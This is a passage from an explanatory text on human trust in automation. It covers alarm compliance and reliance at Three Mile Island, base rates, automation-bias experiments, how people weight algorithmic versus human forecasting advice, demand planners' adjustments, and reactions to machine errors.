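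An autopilot gives its crew fresh evidence every few seconds, but an alarm may stay silent for months. The operator therefore has to decide both whether to act when it sounds and whether to get on with other work when it doesn't.

The limit at which an alarm is set affects both how often it sounds for nothing and how often it misses a failure. Suppose a pump bearing normally runs at about 60 degrees Celsius and gets hotter as it fails. An alarm set at 65 degrees will catch nearly every failing bearing, but it will also sound on hot afternoons. One set at 90 degrees will seldom sound for nothing, but it will miss a bearing that seizes at 85. With the same sensor, moving the limit to reduce one kind of error increases the other, though a better sensor could reduce both.

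### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let it out, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room had led the operators to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. There were other signs of trouble, such as a very hot drain pipe below the valve, but the operators attributed the heat to an earlier slight leak and to steam released before the valve had supposedly closed. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser,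 the tank that controls the system's pressure, and concluded that the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The reactor was losing water, and the loss exposed much of the core and severely damaged it. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency supply running.

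More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave them no useful information. At the design stage, the plant's architect-engineer, Burns and Roe, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

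Many of those alarms were presumably accurate, but they were of little use because an operator who hears a hundred alarms at once can't tell which of them matter. The valve light caused the opposite problem because it indicated that all was well and the operators believed it. The crew got little from the signals of trouble and relied too much on a signal of safety, so asking only whether they trusted their instruments too much or too little would be misleading. Misplaced trust was also only part of what went wrong, as the Commission blamed poor training and inadequate procedures too.

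### Compliance and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer suggested in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, and later developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds. Meyer calls taking no precautions while the alarm is silent "reliance", but "reliance on silence" avoids confusion with the word's broader meaning.

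An operator can trust an alarm when it sounds but not when it is silent, or the reverse. Someone who knows the alarm has missed faults may run to the pump whenever it sounds and still check the bearing temperature every ten minutes. Another operator may never check the temperature, yet respond slowly to the alarm because so many have been false.

There are four possible outcomes in any period:

| | The plant has a fault | The plant has no fault |
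|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | Hit | False alarm |
| Alarm stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, argue that a rational operator's compliance with alarms should depend only on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on silence only on the share of silences that are true. If an alarm never misses a fault but often gives false alarms, the operator should be sceptical of its alarms but trust its silence.

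### How many alarms are true

The share of alarms that are true depends on three quantities. The *base rate*, $p$, is the share of periods in which the plant has a fault. The *hit rate*, $h$, is the share of faulty periods in which the alarm sounds. The *false-alarm rate*, $f$, is the share of fault-free periods in which it sounds anyway. True alarms then occur in $ph$ of all periods and false alarms in $(1-p)f$, so

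$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

The share of alarms that are true can be calculated with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and the alarm has a hit rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over 100,000 periods there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound in 999 of the 99,900 periods without a fault. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are true, or about 9 per cent.

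The alarm is "99 per cent accurate" in the sense that 99 per cent of faults set it off. The operator needs to know the share of alarms that come from faults, which is much lower because there are far more fault-free periods, and some of them set off false alarms. The alarm therefore deserves very little trust when it sounds. Its silence deserves almost complete trust, because only one of the 98,902 silent periods contains a fault.

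Detecting every fault would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent, while reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 50 per cent. A designer who is mainly worried about missing a fault will tend to set the alarm limit closer to normal, which lowers that share.

Whether an operator should respond to such an alarm depends on what is at stake. If a response prevents the damage from a real fault, it is worthwhile when

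$$\text{share of alarms that are true} \times \text{loss from ignoring a fault} > \text{cost of responding}$$

When only 9 per cent of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile only if the loss from ignoring a real fault is at least 11 times the cost of responding. Suppose it costs $1,000 to send a technician to a minor pump, and an ignored fault would cost $5,000. Ignoring an alarm then costs about $450 on average, less than sending the technician, so it is reasonable to ignore the alarm every time it sounds. If a fault could damage the reactor core, the operator should respond every time, even though ten of every eleven responses will be wasted. Responding is harder to justify when the operator is busy, as during an accident, because it leaves less time for other alarms.

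Before deciding whether to act on an alarm, operators can often check another instrument. If the second instrument has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a real fault rises from 9 per cent after the first alarm to 91 per cent when both instruments indicate a fault. A second display fed by the same sensor would add nothing, because it would repeat the sensor's error.

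It is hard to learn any of this from experience. If 9 per cent of alarms are true, the first eight an operator hears have a 47 per cent chance of all being false, so an operator who has heard eight false alarms in a row can't tell whether the alarm is broken or working as designed.

### What false alarms and misses do to people

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report behind a 2007 journal article, tested whether the two responses are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge and pressing a key when it left its permitted range. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of them with a failure. One group worked unaided, and another had a perfect aid that spoke whenever the gauge went out of range. The other two groups had aids that were wrong in 32 trials,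 one only by sounding false alarms and the other only by missing failures. Both of these groups were told which kind of error to expect.

Misses did not affect compliance. When a true alarm sounded, students whose aid missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid, who took 0.41 seconds. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge first. Checking was sensible because only 40 of their 72 alarms were true. They acted on 35 per cent of the false ones.

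The researchers measured reliance on silence by how well students followed the target with the joystick before any alarm or failure in a trial. A student who trusted the silence could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the target. Students whose aid missed failures had to watch the gauge as well, and they followed the target less well than those with the perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms also did worse than those with the perfect aid, and even worse than those with no aid, although their aid never missed a failure and its silence could be trusted. False alarms therefore seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance on silence, whereas misses reduced only reliance on silence.

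Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they may give people the general impression that the aid is bad. The students may instead have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which came in 72 of the 80 trials. The researchers doubt this because these students responded slowly, but the students might have been even slower without looking ahead. They also accepted correct silences about as often as those with the perfect aid (92 compared with 93 per cent). They clearly gave the gauge more attention, but distrust of the silence may not have been the reason.

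The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues avoids some of these problems. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of digits for two seconds each and decided whether each grid contained a 3, which stood for a threat. Before each grid, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none, so both cues were visible events. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Each student also worked for a while without cues, so the researchers could measure how much each cue changed the students' readiness to report a threat.

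Two conditions tested reliance on silence. Green cues were correct 90 per cent of the time in both, while red cues were correct 75 per cent of the time in one and 95 per cent in the other. Students relied on green cues when red cues were 95 per cent accurate, but the researchers found no sign that they did so when red cues were 75 per cent accurate. Making green cues less accurate did not change how students responded to red ones.

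Differences in how noticeable the errors are can't fully explain this result, because students saw both cues and received feedback on both. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so stop relying on silence once they have any reason to doubt the system. The students won or lost the same number of points either way, so the fear would have to come from the word "threat" or from habits formed outside the laboratory.

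Not all the evidence shows that false alarms are the more damaging error. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance on silence, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the share of true alarms. The frequency of faults also matters. Half the trials in both the gauge and the digit experiments contained something to detect, whereas a reactor operator may wait weeks for a real fault. With so few faults, the operator will experience frequent false alarms, few true ones and almost no misses.

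### Missing what the aid misses, and following what it gets wrong

A monitoring aid can also make people miss things they would have noticed without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a 1999 study, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulation in which they followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

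The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an *omission error*, a form of automation bias that comes from relying too much on silence. The aid also gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65 per cent. Following a wrong instruction is a *commission error*, the other form of automation bias, which comes from too much compliance.

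Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful when it got about one event in five wrong. That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a pilot might give up several prompt responses to avoid wrongly shutting down one engine.

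The students' opinions of the aid do not explain their errors very well. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. The students estimated its accuracy at only about 82 per cent on average, yet they still followed it when it was wrong. Those who felt that the aid had taken over some of the responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, so how they divided the work may have mattered more than how accurate they thought the aid was.

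Professional pilots made the same kind of error. In a simulated flight described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them that they could check five other indications of fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

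In a further experiment, Skitka and her colleagues tested several ways to reduce these errors. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a "co-pilot" helped monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The second person made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling people that they must verify the aid's directions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining both kinds of error during training reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. People who have learned to doubt instructions can apply that lesson whenever an instruction appears, but nothing prompts them to check the instruments when the aid misses an event.

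Skitka also tested whether people ignore contradictory gauges because they trust the computer more. In one of several written scenarios, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. They knew whether each source was 80 or 90 per cent reliable. They showed no general preference for the computer, but tended to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially if a real fault could release radioactivity. This makes sense when ignoring a fault does much more harm than responding to a false alarm. Skitka concludes that commission errors come mainly from failing to check other information, and less from seeing it and dismissing it. That is plausible, although reading about a gauge in a scenario takes much less effort than checking one while flying.

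### Regulators' guidance and monitors that learn

*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) provides guidelines for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who check whether plant designs take account of what operators can do. Under the guidelines, operators should know when they can depend on an automatic system and when they need to watch it more closely, and displays should show how reliable it is in different situations. Displays should also help operators tell whether a problem lies in the automation or in the equipment it is connected to, which the valve light at Three Mile Island did not do.

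For alarms, O'Hara and colleagues propose expressing reliability as misses and false alarms. This is much better than a single accuracy figure, but to tell how many alarms are true, an operator also needs the base rate or a record of how many past alarms turned out to be real.

In 2020 the NRC revised its review guidelines and defined automation as a device or system that wholly or partly accomplishes a function or task. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) explain in *Adaptive Automation* that an older definition covered only functions people had previously carried out, while modern systems do things no operator was ever expected to do. Their paper, a research letter rather than official guidance, reviews systems that change how much they do as conditions change, for example when the operator becomes overloaded. These systems generally improved performance, and limited research suggests that they also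 helped operators notice automation failures. O'Hara and Higgins still see a need for people to handle events that designers did not foresee. However, labour makes up more than half of a typical plant's operating and maintenance costs, and the designers of small modular reactors hope to manage with fewer staff, which may leave fewer people to check each alarm.

Monitoring with machine learning does a task that operators never did by hand. A program can learn from records of normal operation how hundreds of readings usually move together, instead of comparing each reading with a fixed limit. It then predicts what each reading should be and raises an alert when the actual reading is very different. This can reveal a fault while every reading is still within its limits, so it may help with the problem Bainbridge described, in which automatic controllers hide a growing fault until it is out of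 control.

The alert is harder to interpret than an ordinary alarm because it means only that the plant is behaving differently from the records. The cause could be a fault in the plant, a faulty sensor or a harmless way of running the plant that the records did not include. The base-rate calculation applies here too, and false alerts become more likely as the number of readings grows. If a program checks 500 readings, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alert in any given fault-free period is 39 per cent.

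### When a monitor names a cause

Many control rooms could also use software that goes beyond detecting a departure and suggests what caused it. O'Hara and colleagues place alarm systems under monitoring and detection, while a computerised operator-support system can help with *situation assessment*, which includes finding the cause of an abnormal condition. They note that reliability is easy to quantify when a system has a simple, well-defined task, and harder when its functions are complex, as they are for many operator-support systems.

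The readings at Three Mile Island show the difficulty. Anyone in the control room could have checked the claim "pressure is below its limit" against another pressure gauge. "The relief valve is stuck open" is an explanation, and the operators had other explanations for the rising water level and the hot drain pipe, though they had never before seen a high level together with low pressure. A program that named the stuck valve would have contradicted their belief that it was closed, and they would have had to decide which was right.

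A monitor becomes a judgmental system when several causes could account for the readings and no rule set in advance determines which is right. A report of a 60 per cent chance of a stuck valve and a 30 per cent chance of a broken pipe is a judgement, and hits and false alarms no longer describe the monitor's performance well. If the pipe turns out to be broken, it isn't obvious whether to count the report as a miss, since it included the right cause but ranked it second. Compliance is also harder to define, because an operator may accept that something is leaking, doubt that it is the valve, and still close the valve's backup since doing so has little downside.

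## Forecasting aids: how people combine a machine's estimate with their own

A forecaster who disagrees with a program can choose a number between its estimate and their own, as the purchasing manager did with her order of 1,400 kettles. Because both estimates are numbers, researchers can measure how far the forecaster moved towards the program's estimate and, given enough cases, work out how far they should have moved.

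Researchers usually study how people combine a machine's estimate with their own by running a *judge-advisor* experiment, a design that goes back to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, which can be the same as the first. The advisor may be a person, a group or a program. Researchers can also show everyone the same number and change only what they say about its source. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the early judge-advisor research.

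Suppose the judge's first estimate is 100, the advice is 140 and the final estimate is 112. The judge has moved 12 of a possible 40, so the weight on advice is 0.3. If the true value is 125, the final estimate is off by 13, compared with 25 for the first estimate. Averaging the first estimate and the advice would have given 120, an error of only 5. But one case can't show that 0.3 was too low. If the true value had been 105, the final estimate would have been off by 7 and the average by 15.

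The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and negative when a judge moves away from the advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, follow the usual practice of counting weights below 0 as 0 and weights above 1 as 1. An average weight can hide large differences between people. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30 per cent of the way towards the advice, or that seven people in ten ignored it and three adopted it.

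### When averaging helps

Averaging works best when the true value lies between the two estimates, because the errors then partly cancel. In the example, 100 is 25 too low and 140 is 15 too high, so the average is only 5 too low. If the true value were 160, the estimates would be too low by 60 and 20, and the average would be too low by 40, which is better than the judge's own estimate but worse than the advice. The average is never off by more than the mean size of the two errors, so averaging is sensible when a judge can't tell which estimate is better.

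A judge who knows how accurate both sources have been can do better. Suppose that neither source tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If $a$ is the judge's typical error, $b$ is the advisor's and $w$ is the weight on advice, the typical error of the final estimate is

$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2a^2 + w^2b^2}$$

"Typical error" here means the square root of the average squared error. The best weight is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.5 when the two estimates are equally accurate. The table shows the results for a manager whose own typical error is 100 kettles.

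| Program's typical error | Manager's error at weight 0.3 | At weight 0.5 | At the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92 | 112 | 89 (weight 0.2) |
| 100 | 76 | 71 | 71 (weight 0.5) |
| 50 | 72 | 56 | 45 (weight 0.8) |

If the program is only as accurate as the manager, she loses very little accuracy by giving it a weight of 0.3. If it is twice as accurate as she is, the same weight gives her an error of 72, when a better weight would give 45 and simply adopting the program's figure would give 50. Improving the program hardly helps her if she keeps the same weight, because 70 per cent of her own error remains in every final estimate. Even with a perfect program, her typical error would be 70.

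Averaging also helps less when the two sources make the same mistakes. If the manager and the program both extrapolate from last year's sales, their forecasts will tend to be too high or too low together. Averaging two equally accurate estimates reduces the typical error by 29 per cent if their errors are independent, but by only 5 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The manager therefore adds most when she has information the program lacks, for example that a nearby competitor is about to close.

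### Why people favour their own estimate

According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move their estimates only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards an advisor's. If the advisor is a randomly chosen person, moving 50 per cent of the way would generally be more accurate. Some researchers attribute this small adjustment to overconfidence. Another explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's, so their own seems better supported.

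One experiment by Logg and colleagues suggests that reasons are not the whole explanation. The researchers asked 403 participants to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing the data on the state or making an estimate, each participant chose which estimate would determine their bonus for accuracy. Eighty-eight per cent chose a statistical model's estimate when the alternative was another participant's, but only 66 per cent did when the alternative was their own.

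The participants were about equally confident in the model in both conditions, but they were more confident in their own estimate than in another participant's. They hadn't made their estimate yet and so had no reasons for it, which means some of this preference must come from a general confidence in themselves. This resembles John Lee's finding that operators of a simulated plant chose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their self-confidence. A manager who ignores a forecast may therefore trust the program but have more confidence in her own judgement.

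This makes it harder to interpret broad findings that people neglect computer advice. *Reliance, trust and heuristics in judgmental forecasting* (2014), a review, reports that this neglect is pervasive in forecasting and increases when the task is more complex or the system seems to perform worse. Some of it may have little to do with computers, since people also discount advice from other people. To find out whether people discount a machine's advice more, researchers have to compare how they respond to the same advice from a machine and from a human.

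### The same number from an expert or a statistical method

In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009), Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues asked participants to forecast a stock price and give a range they expected to contain it. Everyone then received the same advice, but one group was told it came from a human expert and the other that it came from a statistical forecasting method. The advice improved both groups' forecasts and made their ranges more realistic, but participants discounted it much more heavily when they thought it came from the statistical method.

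In a second study, each participant received advice from two sources. When both were labelled as experts or both as statistical methods, the label made no difference to the influence of the advice. When one was labelled as an expert and the other as a statistical method, participants gave much more attention to the expert. The statistical label was therefore a disadvantage in this study only when the other source was labelled as an expert, although the first study shows that it could also be a disadvantage when there was no second source.

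Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. In three experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, forecast songs' chart positions, or predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. The advice was always an average of earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming from either people or an algorithm. In a fourth experiment, they repeated the photograph task but described the human advisor as a single participant.

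| Task | Weight on advice from an "algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart position of songs | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Photograph, with one person as advisor | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In every task, participants gave advice between 0.12 and 0.16 more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. When Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers and asked them to predict its outcome, the researchers expected the opposite, on average predicting that participants would give 0.14 more weight to advice from people. When participants could compare the two advisors directly, 39 of 52 still chose to hear from the algorithm.

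These results can be consistent with those of Önkal and colleagues because the human advisors were very different. Önkal and colleagues compared a statistical method with an expert, while Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with ordinary participants. Someone who trusts experts most, algorithms next and strangers least would behave as participants did in both studies. The claim that people prefer human advice is therefore of little use unless it specifies which humans.

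The subject of the forecast may also matter, though it explains the difference less neatly. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a program's. Those studies suggest that people distrust algorithms on matters of taste, but Logg and colleagues' own participants gave the algorithm more weight even for romantic attraction. The identity of the human advisor may also matter here, since friends know a person's tastes, unlike the 48 strangers in an earlier study.

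The participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments also had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Seeing a machine err can change how people treat it, so these weights describe trust before experience could raise or lower it.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's estimate, chosen at random from 314, and the algorithm's advice as based on all 314 estimates. Averaging implies a weight of 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, falling short of the best weight by 0.26 and 0.66 respectively. The shortfall for the algorithm is partly excusable, because participants could not tell from "based on" 314 estimates whether the algorithm averaged them sensibly. But the result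 also fits the table of kettle forecasts, in which a judge who treats all advice much the same gets little benefit from a better advisor.

### Professionals and advice

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay participants with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups repeated the photograph task and estimated how likely it was that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017.

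The lay participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or people, so the result is not evidence that they distrusted algorithms in particular. Expertise was also not the only difference between the groups, since the professionals were older and almost all men. They made forecasts at work more often than the lay participants did, but averaged only 3.73 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (multiple times a day).

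Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. The professionals and the lay participants were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the lay participants were more accurate than the professionals when it came from the algorithm. The study measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event an 80 per cent chance and it happens, the score is $(0.8-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 = 0.08$. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2.

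Three events are a small basis for that conclusion. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain's departure, but did much worse on sanctions, scoring 1.55, because it gave a 12 per cent chance to something that happened two days before the deadline. A professional who ignored the advice on that question could easily have done better than someone who followed it. With a few more such surprises, the professionals' reluctance to follow the advice would have looked like good judgement. The experiment is much better evidence that they discounted advice than that they were wrong to do so.

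### Choosing a forecast and blending two

The judge in a judge-advisor experiment can move any distance towards the advice, whereas participants in the airline experiment had to choose one estimate or the other. Suppose ten managers each think that a program is slightly more accurate than they are. If they have to choose, all ten pick the program, and a researcher records a unanimous preference for it. If they can blend the estimates, each moves a little more than halfway towards the program's, and the researcher records a weight of perhaps 0.55. If something then makes each manager slightly more confident in their own forecast, the number choosing the program could fall from ten to none, while the weight falls only to 0.45.

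Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, used this distinction to explain why experiments had disagreed about whether people prefer algorithmic or human forecasts. Some experiments used *cue-based* forecasting, in which people predict from several facts about a case, such as ranking a state using its income and number of airports. People in these experiments preferred algorithmic forecasts until they received feedback on the outcomes, and then preferred human ones. Other experiments used *time series*, in which people predict from past values, such as monthly kettle sales. There, people preferred human forecasts before feedback and algorithmic ones afterward.

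The cue-based experiments asked people which forecast they preferred, while the time-series experiments measured how they used advice. Harvey and De Baets therefore ran a time-series experiment in which people stated a preference. Feedback had the same effect as in the cue-based experiments, which suggests that the earlier disagreement came from what researchers asked people to do with the forecasts rather than the type of data.

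The example of the ten managers shows why a choice and a weight can differ in size, but not why feedback should move them in opposite directions. The distinction also doesn't explain the result of Logg and colleagues' song experiment, in which participants saw a graph of each song's earlier positions and revised their forecasts in response to advice, without feedback. Because this was advice-taking with a time series, the earlier pattern suggests that human advice should have had more influence, but the algorithm's advice did. A likely reason is again that the human advice came from ordinary participants.

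Harvey and De Baets also found that showing people how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effects of feedback. This is encouraging for calibrating trust, because a summary of many outcomes is closer than any single result to the steady evidence a pilot gets from an altimeter.

Studies of political forecasting also find that people's preferences are a poor guide to how they use advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* reports that judges preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but for both subjects they preferred a combination of the two when it was available. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. The judges responded mainly to numerical features of the advice, such as how far it was from their first estimate.

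That left open whether preferences matter more when people pick the advisor themselves. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) tested this in two experiments on geopolitical events, in which judges had to request advice from the advisor they preferred. They tended to choose the combined advisor when it was available, but they revised their forecasts no differently from judges who chose another source, and its availability did not make them more accurate. When judges were charged for advice, they asked for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask.

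A company that surveys its staff about a new forecasting program could therefore learn which program they would pick, but not whether they will use its forecasts. The surveys measure something closer to trust as an attitude, while the weight people give to advice measures reliance, and the two were only weakly related in these experiments.

### What demand planners do to the forecast

Companies that use forecasting software usually reverse the order of the judge-advisor experiment. The software produces a forecast first. A *demand planner*, an employee who predicts how much of each product customers will buy, then decides whether to change it. The official reason for a change is that the planner knows about something missing from the software's data, such as a promotion next month.

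Researchers can't calculate the weight on advice because the planner may never have formed an independent estimate. They use *forecast value added*, which compares the forecast's accuracy before and after the planner changes it. Suppose the software predicts sales of 1,200 kettles and the planner raises this to 1,400. If the firm sells 1,340, the error falls from 140 to 60, an improvement of 80. If it sells 1,250, the error rises from 50 to 150, making the forecast worse by 100.

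*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and concluded that planners made too many changes to them. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it. Increases were also more likely to be in the wrong direction, which suggests a general bias towards optimism.

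Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) confirmed the pattern in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them in the same way. Planners typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes typically helped, especially large ones. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting future sales.

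Large downward changes may work well because planners rarely make them without a good reason. Someone who cuts a forecast from 1,200 to 600 has probably heard that a major customer has cancelled an order. But planners can raise a forecast slightly just because it looks a bit low.

People may also raise a forecast because they confuse how much they expect to sell with how much they should stock. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes a study by Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov in which forecasters overestimated sales because they failed to separate the sales forecast from the plan for meeting demand. If a manager expects to sell 1,200 kettles, it can be sensible to order 1,300 to avoid running out. But if she enters 1,300 as her forecast, it will look too optimistic in the records, and a colleague who takes it at face value may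 add another 100 for safety.

Sales records may exaggerate the difference in accuracy between upward and downward changes to a forecast. They leave out customers who found an empty shelf, so a forecast that a planner cut too far can look accurate, whereas one that is too high leaves visible unsold stock. This matters less for companies that record what customers ordered as well as what they received.

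Planners' changes helped often enough in the pooled data that correcting them is better than banning them. Suppose planners' past increases added an average of 200 units to the software's forecasts, but sales exceeded those forecasts by an average of only 80. The firm could then apply 40 per cent of each new increase. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing bias from planners' adjusted forecasts made those forecasts more accurate. Such a correction keeps the planner's information but reduces her influence, as does the formula for the best weight when the program is more accurate than she is.

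### Asking a language model

Statistical programs need past data, so they are little help with questions such as whether a government will fall by Christmas. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can attempt such questions. Researchers have mostly compared these models with human forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, compares several models with people who have a good record on the forecasting website Metaculus, using 464 of the site's questions. The editors of the special issue describe a study of retail forecasting by Abolghasemi and colleagues, in which language models did not consistently beat people, either in ordinary sales periods or during promotions. That study dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to current models.

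Comparing accuracy helps determine how much weight a model's forecast deserves, but not how much weight people will give it. Measuring that requires people to forecast with and without the model's help. Older judge-advisor experiments give everyone one fixed piece of advice from a named source, whereas a chatbot gives reasons along with its number, and the user can question it or ask again. If people favour their own estimates partly because they can't see the reasons for the advice, giving reasons could reduce that tendency, but it could also make a bad forecast more persuasive.

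If the manager tells the model that she expects to sell 1,500 kettles and asks for a second opinion, her figure may influence its answer. A reply of 1,450 would then look like independent support for her estimate but repeat much of her error, so averaging the two would help little. If she asks before forming her own view, she is like a demand planner, who starts from the machine's number and decides whether to change it. She can keep the two estimates separate by writing hers down first and not telling the model what it is.

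People can also put their judgement into a forecasting program beforehand. *Programming Prescience* (2026) is about people who build forecasting bots, which produce forecasts automatically. The builder decides what information the bot uses and how, and may never revise its individual forecasts. The weight on advice can't measure the builder's influence, because their judgement is already part of the machine's estimate.

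## How people react to a wrong output, and why the same error means different things

The participants in Logg and colleagues' study who gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Anyone who uses a machine for long will see it make several, and researchers disagree about how much trust people then lose in it and how much they should lose. An autopilot that misses its altitude by 10 per cent is plainly broken, but a demand forecast with the same percentage error may be as good as anyone could have made.

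### The perfect automation schema

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema in 2002 to explain two seemingly contradictory findings. As Daschner and Obermaier recount, people reported trusting an automated aid more than a human one, yet they were more likely to disuse the automated aid. Under this schema, people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so they trust it more at first and are more disappointed when it errs.

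The schema also includes the belief that a machine's error reveals a basic flaw and will happen again, whereas a person learns from mistakes. This belief is separate from the expectation of perfection. Someone who never expected much from a machine may still conclude from one error that it is broken, and someone who expected perfection may be surprised by an error but put it down to bad luck.

The belief that a machine will repeat its errors is often correct. If a baggage-screening program with fixed rules overlooks a knife in an image, it will overlook it every time it processes that image until somebody changes the program. A human screener might notice the knife on a second look. But a forecasting program that twice predicts sales of 1,200 kettles from the same data can be wrong the first time and right the second if customers behave differently.

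### Fault or bad luck

A screening program that misses a knife in a suitcase has a shortcoming, though possibly one its designers accepted, because the knife was there when the program checked. A forecast of 1,200 kettles, however, may turn out too high because of a heatwave that nobody could have foreseen, in which case even the best possible method would have been wrong.

How much an error should reduce trust depends on how much more often a flawed machine makes such an error than a sound one does:

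$$\text{odds of a flaw after the error} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of the error if flawed}}{\text{chance of the error if sound}}$$

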